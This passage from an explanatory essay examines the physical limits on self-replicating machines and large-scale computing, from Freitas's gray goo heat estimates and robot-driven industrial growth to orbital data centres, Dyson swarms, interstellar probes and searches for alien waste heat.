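A 41-fold delay would stretch the two hours to three and a half days. Shortages also limit the total mass of machines, which Freitas did not calculate. If these designs got all their sulphur from living things, it would run out when the machines weighed 2.5 to 5 percent as much as the life they had started with. Designs with less sulphur could reach a larger mass. A lack of iron similarly limits the growth of plankton in parts of the open ocean.

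### Why heat matters more

Drexler had estimated that building carbon-rich products by straightforward methods would release about 100 megajoules (million joules, or MJ) of heat per kilogram. Freitas multiplied this by the mass of all living matter, 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms, to get 5 × 10²³ joules for the last doubling. By the radiation formula given earlier, his model Earth sheds an extra 10¹⁶ watts when it is 4 °C warmer. The last doubling therefore takes at least

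5 × 10²³ joules ÷ 10¹⁶ watts = 5 × 10⁷ seconds

or about 20 months. He chose 4 °C because he thought climate scientists would notice that much warming immediately.

Heat would start to slow the machines long before the last doubling. At 100 seconds per copy, they would release 10¹⁶ watts once they weighed 10 million tonnes in total, a tiny fraction of the weight of all living matter. After that the heat output can't rise, so each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. The earlier doublings together take about as long as the last one, so the whole process would take more than three years, not 20 months. Freitas does count the earlier doublings in another example, where he lets the Earth's average temperature reach 27 °C and gets seven months.

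These times depend directly on the heat released per kilogram. The table gives his figures for the last doubling alone.

| Heat released per kilogram | 4 °C of warming | Surface at 100 °C |
|---|---|---|
| 100 MJ | 20 months | 12 days |
| 10 MJ | 2 months | 28 hours |
| 1 MJ | 6 days | 3 hours |
| 0.1 MJ | 14 hours | 17 minutes |

Drexler thought 0.1 MJ might be possible with nearly reversible chemistry, although Freitas knew of no design that could achieve it. At that level, the whole process could take little more than a day with only 4 °C of warming, so heat would hardly protect the living world. Even these machines could not copy themselves every 100 seconds until the process was complete, because the Earth's surface would reach about 380 °C and their food would burn.

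Another problem with the 20-month figure is that Freitas applied Drexler's 100 MJ to every kilogram of living matter, when the estimate was for each kilogram of finished product. He expected only 23 percent of living matter to become machines. The last doubling would make half of those machines and release about 5.5 × 10²² joules, so it would take about two months. Fuel would also be short, because burning all living matter would release only about 10²³ joules by Freitas's figures. Unless the machines also used sunlight, they would have to burn more than half of their food to turn the rest into copies.

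### How much living matter is there?

Freitas's estimate of the carbon in living things now looks about double what it should be. *Estimates for the Prebiotic Reaction Volume Necessary for the Origin of Life* uses a published total of 550 billion tonnes (5.5 × 10¹⁴ kilograms), of which plants hold about 450 billion tonnes. It treats nine-tenths of the carbon in plants as non-living wood.

Carbon's share of body weight is also uncertain. For animals, *Quantifying the relationship between genetic diversity and population size suggests natural selection* uses 15 percent instead of Freitas's 23, assuming that bodies are 70 percent water and that carbon makes up half of the rest. Trees contain less water, so their share is higher. The totals are rough in any case, with ranges in *The sizes of life* spanning about a factor of 100 for most small organisms and 10 for large ones.

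Halving the carbon removes only one of the 109 doublings, so the two-hour figure barely changes. It would halve the heat, though, because there would be half as many machines to build. With the corrections above, the whole process would take about two months at 100 MJ per kilogram and 4 °C of warming.

### Finney's and McCluskey's objections

Readers on two mailing lists criticized the paper within weeks. *Freitas on Gray Goo* (Finney, 2000) called the 20-month scenario absurd because it assumes that the machines limit their growth to avoid detection, even though people would notice a missing city before they noticed 4 °C of warming. This criticism of the scenario is fair, but the heat limit applies whether or not the machines try to avoid detection.

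Finney also thought 100 MJ per kilogram was too pessimistic, since Freitas's own figure for plants was 38 MJ. At 10 MJ, the seven-month case would shrink to about three weeks. The comparison with plants is weak, because 38 MJ is roughly the energy stored in sugar per kilogram of carbon, not the heat a plant gives off while making the sugar. Bacteria are a better guide. The physicist Jeremy England's figures for *E. coli* imply about 5 MJ of heat per kilogram of dry mass, so Finney's 10 MJ is reasonable. However, those bacteria were growing in a rich broth, and a machine that had to break down wood might give off more heat.

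McCluskey (2000), in *New paper on Grey Goo problem*, suggested that the machines could carry heat away from where they were feeding. This is a serious objection. Freitas calculated that releasing the energy in all living matter would warm that matter by about 5,000 °C if the heat stayed in it, but would warm the oceans and land by only about 0.01 °C if the heat spread evenly through them. That energy is no more than the Earth now gains from the greenhouse effect in about five years. Heat therefore limits the machines' speed mainly because it takes time to leave where the machines release it. Air conducts heat poorly, and Freitas did not model how wind and rising air would carry heat away.

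McCluskey also argued that replicators could do as much harm by killing most living things and converting only a tenth of them as by converting them all, and that this might be ten times faster. This matters a great deal for safety but less for filling the environment with computers, because the other nine-tenths would not become machines.

Both critics complained that the paper treats detection as hard and defence as easy. Freitas imagined 10²¹ tiny monitors that would check every plant and animal cell on Earth about once a year. Finney replied that people who could build those monitors would be far ahead of anyone whose replicators wasted more energy than plants do. McCluskey pointed out that AIDS and wildfires caused great damage even when people detected them early. Freitas's calculations show that heat would slow the final stages, but not that anyone could stop the machines in that time.

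### What bacteria prove

Bacteria show that microscopic self-replicators are possible. The fastest ones divide every 15 to 20 minutes. At 20 minutes per doubling, a single cell could produce as many bacteria as there are on Earth, about 5 × 10³⁰, in 34 hours.

Bacteria have not overrun the planet in more than three billion years because they run out of food, poison their surroundings with waste, and get eaten. Each kind also digests only some materials and needs a suitable temperature and acidity. An artificial replicator might tolerate more, but it would still need material and energy. Plants could grow back faster than a slow replicator consumed them. Freitas estimated that consumption would match regrowth at somewhere between 0.4 and 10 percent of all living matter per year.

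### Is there a minimum heat for making a copy?

England (2012), in *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication*, tried to find the least heat that any replicator must give off. Every microscopic process can in principle run backwards, and the more entropy it produces, the less likely that is. If a replicator makes copies at a rate g, and each copy turns back into its ingredients at a rate δ, the bound is

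entropy produced per copy ≥ k × ln(g ÷ δ)

A machine that copies itself quickly (large g) and breaks down slowly (small δ) must release more heat. England compared RNA with DNA. A strand of RNA that doubles every hour and lasts about four years must release at least 7 kilocalories per mole, and the reaction that joins it supplies about 10. DNA lasts so much longer that it would have to release at least 16, so it could not copy itself at the same speed using that reaction.

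Nobody can measure how often a bacterium reverts to the nutrients it grew from, so to estimate the minimum heat of replication, England used the chance that all 1.6 billion links in its proteins would break within one 20-minute division. A single link lasts about 600 years. By this estimate, *E. coli* gives off less than three times the minimum heat. MIT News' *How quickly can a bacterium grow*, which reports the version published in 2013, gives a ratio of at most about six. Either ratio would put the minimum at roughly 1 to 2 MJ per kilogram of dry mass, well above Drexler's 0.1.

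Other physicists have rejected this use of the bound. Saakian and Qian (2016), in *Nonlinear Stochastic Dynamics of Complex Systems, III*, pointed out that death is not birth in reverse, and that a living thing gives off heat even when it isn't reproducing. Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, argued that if each copy could turn directly back into its ingredients at a steady rate, the laws of thermodynamics would also make those ingredients assemble into new copies at least as quickly without any parent, so the machines would not be replicating at all. Real replicators decay into something else, such as dead cells, at a rate that has no fixed relation to the heat given off in making them.

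Kolchinsky put the actual death rate of *E. coli*, about one in 2,000 per generation, into the formula and got a minimum dissipation of only 7.6 kT per division. A cell dissipates more than that when it splits one molecule of ATP, its usual fuel, and about 50 billion times more over a whole division. Kolchinsky's argument is convincing. England's bound is correct for a process and its exact reverse, but it doesn't set a useful minimum for a self-copying machine, so it can't rule out 0.1 MJ per kilogram.

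### Why rock is poor food

Living matter supplies both carbon and energy, which are scarce in ordinary rock. A replicator would have to process about 1.6 tonnes of average crust to collect enough carbon for a one-kilogram machine that is half carbon. Carbonate rocks such as limestone are richer in carbon, and in total they hold about 10,000 times as much of it as living things do. But that carbon has already combined with oxygen, so it can't serve as fuel. Turning carbon dioxide into diamond takes at least 33 MJ per kilogram of diamond.

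Other energy sources in rock are just as poor. Oxidizing the iron in some minerals releases 0.75 MJ per kilogram, compared with 16 MJ for burning sugar, and most rocks have already oxidized. Freitas expected working nanomachines to need at least 100,000 watts per cubic metre. Radioactivity in rock supplies less than a hundred-billionth of that.

Machines made of silicon, aluminium and oxygen would have plenty of material, but they would have to run on sunlight. Freitas calculated that collectors covering all the land could provide about 6 × 10¹⁵ watts, enough to build 60,000 tonnes of machines per second if each kilogram took 100 MJ. At that rate, the machines would convert roughly the top centimetre of the continents in 2.6 years.

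Growth would no longer be exponential by then, because new machines would only shade old ones. At the same steady rate, rebuilding the full 35-kilometre thickness of the continental crust would take about 9 million years. Floating machines would reach this point even sooner. If each were two micrometres wide, they would block most of the Earth's sunlight once they weighed about 1.4 billion tonnes in total, which would take only 0.2 percent of the carbon in the air. Sunlight is therefore a much tighter limit than copying speed on turning most of the planet's matter into computers.

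### Robots that build robots

Self-replication does not require tiny machines. A system of mines, power stations, factories and robots could copy itself without any one machine being able to do so. The important quantity is its payback time, the time it takes to produce everything needed to build another one. If it reinvests all its output, then

shortest doubling time = 0.69 × payback time

since 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. The slowest part of the system to replace itself limits the rest.

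*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates how fast a fully automated economy could grow, using United States government tables of what 402 industries buy from one another. If robots and AI did all the work with 2017 production methods, physical output could double about every year, or every 20 months if people consumed half of it. The robots would be a minor cost, because a $30,000 robot that replaced $30-an-hour labour around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks. Growth would start more slowly because today's economy makes few robots or machine tools. Electricity generation would take about four years to double the first time and two years the second.

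*The AI industrial explosion, part 1* notes that a 2025 study by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought also suggests a doubling time of about a year. Forethought researchers expect growth to accelerate after that. In *When will AI transform the physical world*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for doubling times of a week. They describe three phases, in which AI first directs human workers, then robots build robots without human help, and finally factories work with atomic precision.

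Binder's series also considers what better technology could do without atomic precision. *The AI industrial explosion, part 4* designs a solar power system to last one year instead of twenty-five, which saves most of the material. With storage and 1,000 kilometres of power lines, the system would return the energy used to build it in about 10 days, so it could double in a week at best. Including the energy needed to build the factories raises the doubling time to 13 days, and construction delays raise it to 16. The calculation covers only energy. Robots and chips have longer supply chains and could take longer to double.

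| System | Doubling time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Freitas's replicator | 100 seconds or less | assumed |
| Fastest bacteria | 15–20 minutes | observed |
| Short-lived solar power system | 16 days | calculated minimum |
| Humanoid robot production | 6 months | observed, 2022–2025 |
| Fully automated economy, 2017 methods | about 1 year | calculated |
| All robot production, average | 3 years | observed, 2022–2025 |

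The observed robot figures come from Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*. They measure people building robots, not robots copying themselves. Humanoid production also started from a very low level, about 16,000 in 2025. Epoch AI finds that the supply of high-precision gears currently limits production to about 500,000 humanoids per year. At the recent growth rate, manufacturers would reach that limit in two and a half years, though gear suppliers will probably expand.

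Chips could be a harder closure problem. In the comments on Binder's first part, a reader argued that chip factories are so complex and slow to build that they might slow everything else down. Binder replied that they are a small share of the equipment an economy needs, and that building more of them could compensate for the long delays, but had not studied the question in detail. A part that is a small share of the cost can still be hard to replace, and robots can't work without chips.

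The economists Jones and Tonetti object more broadly that the few tasks machines can't do will limit output even after machines take over most others. Binder answers that if people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers. That is only a little over four doublings, so an economy that doubled every year would have about four years to automate the remaining tasks.

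If growth continued at one doubling per year, humanity's energy use would rise from 2 × 10¹³ watts to 10¹⁵ watts in less than six years. At 16 days per doubling, the same rise would take three months. Binder's short-lived solar power system would need about 880 million tonnes of copper to supply 10¹⁵ watts, nine-tenths of the world's known reserves.

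## Computing beyond the Earth

Computers in orbit could run on sunlight that would otherwise miss the Earth, and most of their heat would go straight into space. Companies flew the first data-centre AI chips there in 2025 and 2026. Futurists have proposed much larger projects, including swarms that would use the Sun's whole output and probes that would settle other galaxies. The main obstacle near the Earth is the cost of launching hardware, while expansion between the stars is limited mainly by the speed of light.

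### Power and cooling in orbit

Most designs use a dawn-dusk orbit, which follows the line between day and night and keeps a satellite almost always in sunlight. Google's *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a solar panel in this orbit would collect up to eight times as much energy as it would at middle latitudes on Earth. Forethought's independent analysis, *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), estimates three to five times as much, because it compares orbit with a good site on the ground.

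Sunlight above the atmosphere carries about 1,360 watts per square metre. If silicon cells cover 90 percent of a panel and turn 22 percent of the light into electricity, each square metre produces about 270 watts, so a gigawatt takes 3.7 square kilometres of panels.

Nearly all of that power becomes heat, and in a vacuum there is no air or water to carry it away. A satellite can only radiate it. By the Stefan–Boltzmann law, a perfect radiator at 300 kelvins emits 459 watts from each square metre of surface. A flat panel radiates from both sides, so shedding one gigawatt takes

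10⁹ watts ÷ (2 × 459 watts per square metre) = 1.1 × 10⁶ square metres

or about 1.1 square kilometres, if the panel emits perfectly and nothing warms it.

Feilden, Oltean and Johnston (2024) worked through a more realistic case in *Why we should train AI in space*, a white paper from the company Starcloud. Their radiator, at 20 °C, emits 770 watts per square metre from its two sides but absorbs 123 watts of sunlight and 14 watts from the Earth. The figure for the Earth is too low because they assumed that the coating absorbs only 9 percent of the Earth's infrared, as it does of sunlight, whereas a surface that emits infrared well also absorbs it well. With this corrected, the radiator sheds about 585 watts per square metre, so each gigawatt needs 1.7 square kilometres of radiator. This is still less than half the size of the solar panels.

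Weight is a bigger problem than area. The International Space Station's radiators shed about 13 watts per kilogram, so shedding a gigawatt would take 77,000 tonnes of them. Forethought thinks carbon-fibre panels could shed 170 to 360 watts per kilogram, which would cut this to between 2,800 and 5,900 tonnes, but nobody has flown radiators like that. Running the radiators hotter also helps, because a panel at 60 °C emits about 50% more heat than one at 27 °C. The chips limit how hot the radiators can run, since they slow down above about 83 °C and the coolant has to be well below that.

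### What has flown and what companies plan

Starcloud launched a 60-kilogram satellite with one Nvidia H100 chip in November 2025. In *Our Project Suncatcher prototype satellite is in orbit*, Beals (2026) announced Google's first launch on 1 October 2026. Four weeks later, Beals (2026), in *We’ve received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite*, reported the first AI response from one of Google's own data-centre chips in orbit.

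Google's test satellite carries only four chips, and its solar panels supply about a kilowatt, according to The Free Press Journal's *AI Data Centres In Space?* WXXI News' *Google launches Project Suncatcher, a step towards AI data centers in space* (2026) reports that the chips can run for only 15 minutes at a time because of the heat. Google plans to launch two more satellites in 2027 to test laser links between them. Its long-term design groups 81 satellites within a kilometre of a central one.

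SpaceX has the largest plan for orbital data centres. The FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX’s Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026) describes the company's request to the American communications regulator for up to one million satellites at altitudes of 500 to 2,000 kilometres. SpaceX called this the "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization", meaning one that uses the whole output of its star. It also asked the regulator to waive the usual launch deadlines and the financial bond that backs them, so the application doesn't commit it to building anything.

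Each satellite would carry roughly one rack of AI chips. In June, TechSpot's *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX's 230-foot-wide orbital AI data center satellite* (2026) reported that the first model, AI1, would have 120 kilowatts of continuous computing power and up to 110 square metres of radiators. Engadget's later *SpaceX to use NVIDIA GPUs for its Starmind project* (2026) gives 175 kilowatts and 1,700 square feet (158 square metres). Either version would have to radiate about 1,100 watts per square metre. A two-sided panel would need to be at nearly 50 °C to do that in darkness, or about 60 °C with the sunlight and Earth's heat from Starcloud's example. Cooling therefore looks possible, but with a small margin.

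A million such satellites would provide 175 gigawatts, about three times what the world's data centres draw now but only one part in 2 × 10¹⁵ of the Sun's output. KALW's *Google’s Project Suncatcher aims to put data centers in space* (2026) quotes an objection from an environmental group, which puts their weight at 4 tonnes each. If a rocket carried 150 tonnes and a satellite lasted five years, maintaining the fleet would take about 15 launches a day. The astronomer Aaron Boley told KALW that putting each ton in orbit takes 10 to 30 tons of fuel, and that much of the exhaust could end up in the upper atmosphere.

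### Radiation and repairs

Radiation in orbit gradually wears chips out and flips bits at random. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues put Google's Trillium chip in a proton beam to measure both effects. They expect a chip behind about a centimetre of aluminium to absorb roughly 150 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation) a year, or 750 in five years. In the tests, the chip's memory began to malfunction at 2,000 rads, and one chip absorbed 15,000 without permanent damage.

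Random errors could cause more trouble. The chip silently produced a wrong result about once every 17 rads, or once every six weeks in orbit. Someone asking a chatbot a question would hardly ever notice. But a training run on 10,000 chips would have an error like this about every six minutes, and a bad number in one chip can spread to every copy of the model. The Google team says the effect on training needs more study. In the same tests, memory errors that the chip could detect but not correct occurred once every 44 rads, or three to four times a year in orbit. Forethought, which expects radiation to be manageable, assumes no more than 0.1 of these errors a year.

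Nobody can replace a failed chip in orbit. Forethought assumes, based on experience on the ground, that 9 percent of chips fail each year. At that rate, 38 percent will have failed after five years, leaving the solar panels and radiators that served them unused.

Training also needs much faster links than satellites have. Commercial laser links carry 1 to 100 gigabits per second over thousands of kilometres, while Google's design needs about 10,000 gigabits per second. Its satellites would therefore fly only 100 to 200 metres apart, where much more of each beam reaches the receiver. A laboratory version of the link has sent 800 gigabits per second each way. Forethought expects orbital data centres to run finished models rather than train new ones, at least early on.

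### Would it be cheaper?

Launching a kilogram currently costs $1,500 to $2,900, according to The Free Press Journal. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues found that SpaceX's price has fallen by about 20 percent each time the total mass it has launched doubles:

price = starting price × 0.8^(number of doublings)

The price falls from $1,800 after 400 tonnes have been launched to $200 after the total has doubled nearly ten times, to 370,000 tonnes. That would take about 1,800 flights of Starship, SpaceX's new rocket. By one estimate, this could happen by about 2035. Starship had flown 11 times by early 2026, and SpaceX had not yet reused its upper stage.

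At $200 per kilogram, launching a satellite like those in SpaceX's Starlink network would cost $810 a year for each kilowatt it supplies. American data centres pay $570 to $3,000 for the same amount of electricity. This comparison leaves out the cost of the satellite itself.

Forethought estimated whole costs for a gigawatt of computing over five years.

| Data centre | Cost (billions of dollars) |
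|---|---|
| On Earth, connected to the grid | 37.6 |
| On Earth, with its own solar and gas power | 36.8 |
| In orbit, launch at $250 per kilogram | 48.2 |
| In orbit, launch at $100 per kilogram | 35.0 |
| In orbit, launch at $50 per kilogram | 30.3 |

Chips and other computing hardware account for $25.6 billion of the total cost in every case. Even if power, cooling and buildings were free, a grid-connected data centre would therefore cost less than a third less, and the most optimistic orbital case is only 18 percent cheaper than the cheapest one on the ground. Avoiding the wait for a grid connection may be worth more to a company than that saving.

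Starcloud's own estimate is far more optimistic. Feilden and colleagues put the cost of 40 megawatts over ten years, excluding the chips, at $8.2 million in orbit and $167 million on land. Their estimate puts the computers, solar panels and radiators on a single 100-ton launch, though elsewhere in the paper they allow extra launches for the panels and radiators. At 70 kilowatts per ton, the figure for SpaceX's AI1, the same equipment would weigh about 570 tons and need six launches.

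### How big can one solid computer be?

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues think that terawatts of computing could fit into dawn-dusk orbits around the Earth. A terawatt is about a twentieth of humanity's energy use. Computing that needs far more power than these orbits can supply would have to be built around the Sun instead. The machine could in principle be a single object, but if it grew large enough, its own gravity would crush it.

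Sandberg estimated the largest possible size for a ball of diamond. The crystal should give way when the work of squeezing two atoms together equals the energy of the bond between them, which happens at a pressure of roughly

bond energy ÷ (bond length)³ = 6 × 10⁻¹⁹ J ÷ (1.54 × 10⁻¹⁰ m)³ = 1.6 × 10¹¹ pascals

The pressure at the centre of a ball of density ρ and radius R is 2πGρ²R²/3, where G is the gravitational constant. For diamond, this pressure equals the material's compressive strength when the radius is about 9,760 kilometres, one and a half times the Earth's. Halving the density at the same strength would double this radius and quadruple the mass.

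This limit is rough and probably too strict for plain diamond. In 2021, experimenters at the National Ignition Facility in California used lasers to squeeze diamond to 2 × 10¹² pascals, twelve times Sandberg's figure, and it kept its crystal structure. That pressure would allow a radius three or four times larger. But a computer would have cooling channels and moving parts, which would collapse at much lower pressures.

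Heat is the tighter limit. At 300 kelvins, a ball with a 9,760-kilometre radius radiates 5.5 × 10¹⁷ watts, only three times the sunlight that reaches the Earth and little more than a billionth of the Sun's output. Sandberg also considered storing data in the much denser matter of white dwarf stars, which might hold 10²⁹ bits per cubic centimetre, but he was unsure whether that matter could compute. Many small machines in separate orbits avoid the crushing pressure inside a single large ball and have far more surface to radiate heat.

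### Capturing the Sun's whole output

The physicist Freeman Dyson suggested in 1960 that an advanced civilization might surround its star with collectors. A solid shell would be unstable, so later designs use a Dyson swarm, made of many separate collectors in orbit. The Sun gives off 3.86 × 10²⁶ watts, about 2 × 10¹³ times what humanity uses. By the growth formula given earlier, humanity's energy use would match the Sun's output in about 1,500 years if it grew 2 percent a year, or about 200 years at 15 percent. Nachtrieb and Smith call this the Dyson limit.

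A swarm that covered the whole sky at the Earth's distance from the Sun would have an area of 2.8 × 10²³ square metres. At one kilogram per square metre, it would take 85 percent of the mass of Mercury. SpaceX's Starlink satellites weigh about 5.5 kilograms for each square metre of solar panel, and a swarm built like them would take nearly five times the mass of Mercury. A swarm closer to the Sun could be smaller.

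Lifting all of Mercury's material out of the planet's gravity would take about 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules, which the Sun releases in 80 minutes. In a 2013 paper, *Eternity in six hours*, Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg described how early solar collectors could power the mining and launching of material for more collectors. They assumed that each batch takes five years to process and put into orbit, and that a tenth of the collected energy goes into lifting material. On those assumptions, Mercury would be gone in 31 years. The plan depends on mines and factories that copy themselves on another planet, which nobody has come close to building.

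### Do nested shells help?

A swarm absorbs sunlight and radiates the same amount of power in the infrared. In the late 1990s the American futurist Robert Bradbury proposed using that waste heat to run a second swarm outside the first, then a third, and so on. He called the result a Matrioshka brain, after Russian nesting dolls.

A layer at temperature T₂ that receives heat from something at T₁ can turn at most a fraction 1 − T₂/T₁ of it into work. If it uses that work to erase bits at the Landauer limit for its own temperature, and P is the power flowing through it, then

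bits erased per second = (P ÷ k ln 2) × (1/T₂ − 1/T₁)

The same power passes through every layer, because computing turns all the work back into heat. In the sum over all layers, each layer's 1/T₁ cancels the 1/T₂ of the layer inside it, so the total depends only on the temperatures of the star and the outermost layer. The table shows the calculation for three layers around the Sun, whose surface temperature is 5,772 kelvins.

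| Layer | Distance from the Sun (Earth = 1) | Mass at 1 kg/m² | Usable as work | Bits erased per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 K | 0.16 | 2% of Mercury | 83% | 3.3 × 10⁴⁶ |
| 500 K | 0.62 | 33% of Mercury | 50% | 4.0 × 10⁴⁶ |
| 250 K | 2.5 | 5.3 Mercurys | 50% | 8.1 × 10⁴⁶ |
| All three | | 5.6 Mercurys | | 1.5 × 10⁴⁷ |
| One layer at 250 K, alone | 2.5 | 5.3 Mercurys | 96% | 1.5 × 10⁴⁷ |

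So the two inner layers add nothing. In 2023 the astronomer Jason Wright, using a more careful treatment that includes the entropy of the light itself, also found little or no advantage in nesting for this kind of computing. He concluded that the best use of limited material is generally a small, hot swarm. The table shows why, since halving the temperature of a single layer roughly doubles the bits it can erase but takes sixteen times the area.

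Nesting could still help machines that, like today's chips, use a fixed amount of energy per operation, well above the Landauer limit. Because each layer reuses the same energy, the work in the three layers adds up to 1.83 times the Sun's output, compared with 0.96 times for the single layer. But silicon chips would fail in the two inner layers.

Centauri Dreams' *Cloud Computing at Astronomical Scales* (2021) describes another proposal, which would avoid taking planets apart. The astronomer Greg Laughlin and colleagues would build computers from the carbon-rich dust that ageing stars blow into space. They expected that within about a century, growth in computing would need all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. As one reader pointed out, a civilization can't stop growing while it waits for its star to age, and the Sun won't reach that stage for billions of years.

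### Spreading to other stars

Armstrong and Sandberg focused on using a completed swarm to launch self-replicating probes to other galaxies, where each would build a new swarm and send out more probes. Because the universe is expanding, the number of galaxies a probe can ever reach depends on its speed. They calculated that probes could reach 116 million galaxies at half the speed of light and about 4 billion at 99 percent of it. The "six hours" in their title is the time the Sun takes to supply the energy to launch all the probes.

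The Sun emits about 8 × 10³⁰ joules in six hours. If none were wasted, that energy could send a little under 4 tonnes to each of 4 billion galaxies at 99 percent of light speed. The probes would also have to survive the trip and stop. At that speed, a dust grain weighing a millionth of a gram hits with the energy of 130 kilograms of TNT. To stop, a perfect antimatter rocket would need a starting mass of about 14 kilograms for every kilogram it brought to rest, although the expansion of the universe would slow the probes somewhat on the longest journeys. Nobody knows how to build such a probe, so the energy supply is the most believable part of the plan.

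However fast machines copy themselves, they can't arrive anywhere before light does. If a civilization spreads outwards at a steady speed, the radius of its territory is proportional to time, so its volume, and with it the number of stars, grows with the cube of time. Nachtrieb and Smith calculated when this ends exponential growth. For the energy in a sphere of evenly spread stars,

growth rate = 3 × speed of the edge ÷ radius

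A civilization's edge cannot move faster than light, so its energy supply cannot keep growing by 15 percent a year once its radius reaches 20 light-years. Only about a hundred star systems lie within that distance of Earth. Growth of 1 percent a year can last until the radius reaches 300 light-years. The maximum rate keeps falling as the civilization expands, and at a radius of 10,000 light-years, doubling its energy supply would take at least 2,600 years.

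### Kurzweil's 300 years

Kurzweil suggested in 2002 that intelligence could saturate the universe within 300 years. His growth rate of a thousandfold per decade gives a factor of 10⁹⁰ over that period, which he compared with Lloyd's estimate that the universe holds about 10⁹⁰ bits. The 300-year figure applies only if the speed of light is not a limit, which he called a conjecture. He hoped that a superintelligent civilization would find shortcuts such as wormholes. He did not rely on quantum entanglement because it transmits only randomness.

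Without shortcuts, the figure is wrong by a very wide margin. Light that left in 2002 will have travelled 300 light-years by 2302, passing a few hundred thousand stars. The centre of our galaxy is about 26,000 light-years away, and the Milky Way alone has over 100 billion stars. The region now more than about 17 billion light-years away makes up some 95 percent of the volume that astronomers can observe, and its galaxies are receding so fast that light sent today will never reach them.

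Shortcuts through space would not make growth at Kurzweil's rate sustainable either. The comparison mixes growth in speed with an amount of memory, and energy would run out first. At the Landauer limit at room temperature, the Sun's whole output could erase 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ bits per second. That is less than 10²⁴ times what today's data centres could do if they all used Nvidia's B200, so growth at Kurzweil's rate would need all of the Sun's output in under 80 years. The stars in the observable universe give off less than 10²³ times as much light as the Sun. Even with instant travel, the same growth would need all of their output within about 155 years, unless the computers were reversible or much colder.

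### Waiting for a colder universe

Space is at 2.7 kelvins, and as the universe expands it will keep cooling for over a trillion years, to around 10⁻³⁰ kelvins. The accelerating expansion produces a trace of radiation that stops space from getting colder than that. Since the Landauer limit is proportional to temperature, a joule saved until then could erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits as it can now. In 2017 Sandberg, Armstrong and Milan Ćirković suggested that advanced civilizations might therefore store their resources and go dormant, which would explain why nobody has seen them. They called this the aestivation hypothesis, after the summer sleep of some animals.

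Charles Bennett, who had shown that computers can avoid erasing information, replied in 2019 with the economist Robin Hanson and the physicist Jess Riedel. They argued that the 10³⁰ figure assumes a computer can get rid of entropy only by sending heat into the background of space. It could instead move the entropy into anything not yet at maximum disorder. For example, a computer can swap a random bit for a blank one in memory without having to release any minimum amount of heat. The universe is full of much larger stores of order. Each bit of order can absorb one bit of a computer's errors, now or in a trillion years, and waiting does not create more order.

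This reply seems right, and it removes the main reason to wait. It doesn't include a design for a machine that uses these stores without wasting most of them, so a civilization with poor technology might still gain from waiting. But waiting also loses resources, because stars burn their fuel whether or not anyone uses it, and distant galaxies drift out of reach. Sandberg and his co-authors recognized that sleeping civilizations would want to prevent such losses, and astronomers might be able to see them doing it.

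### Looking for waste heat

Active civilizations should be easier to find than dormant ones. A swarm that uses starlight for computing has to give off the same power as heat, so it would look like a star too dim in visible light and too bright in infrared. In 2015 a team that included Wright published a search of about 100,000 galaxies seen by NASA's infrared telescope WISE, and none appeared to be turning more than about 85 percent of its starlight into waste heat. A few dozen were unusually bright in infrared, but dust warmed by young stars can have the same effect.

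Searches for single swarms have come closer to a detection but have not made one. In 2024, Project Hephaistos, led from Uppsala University in Sweden, examined about 5 million stars and picked out seven candidates, all small, dim red dwarfs. Radio astronomers soon found radio sources close to three of the seven, probably dusty galaxies far behind them. Sharper images of one of these sources confirmed that it was a distant galaxy with an active black hole.

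The searches have large gaps. WISE was most sensitive to objects at a few hundred kelvins, so it could miss a swarm as cold as 50 kelvins, and Hephaistos looked only for swarms that blocked at least a tenth of their star's light. Kurzweil argued that any civilization slightly older than ours would have needed only a few centuries to fill its part of space, and that we are probably the first because we see no sign of others. The galaxy survey gives this some support because a civilization had billions of years to spread through each of those galaxies, and none seems to have used nearly all the starlight. But we would see the same thing if other civilizations exist and none wanted to expand this way, or none could.
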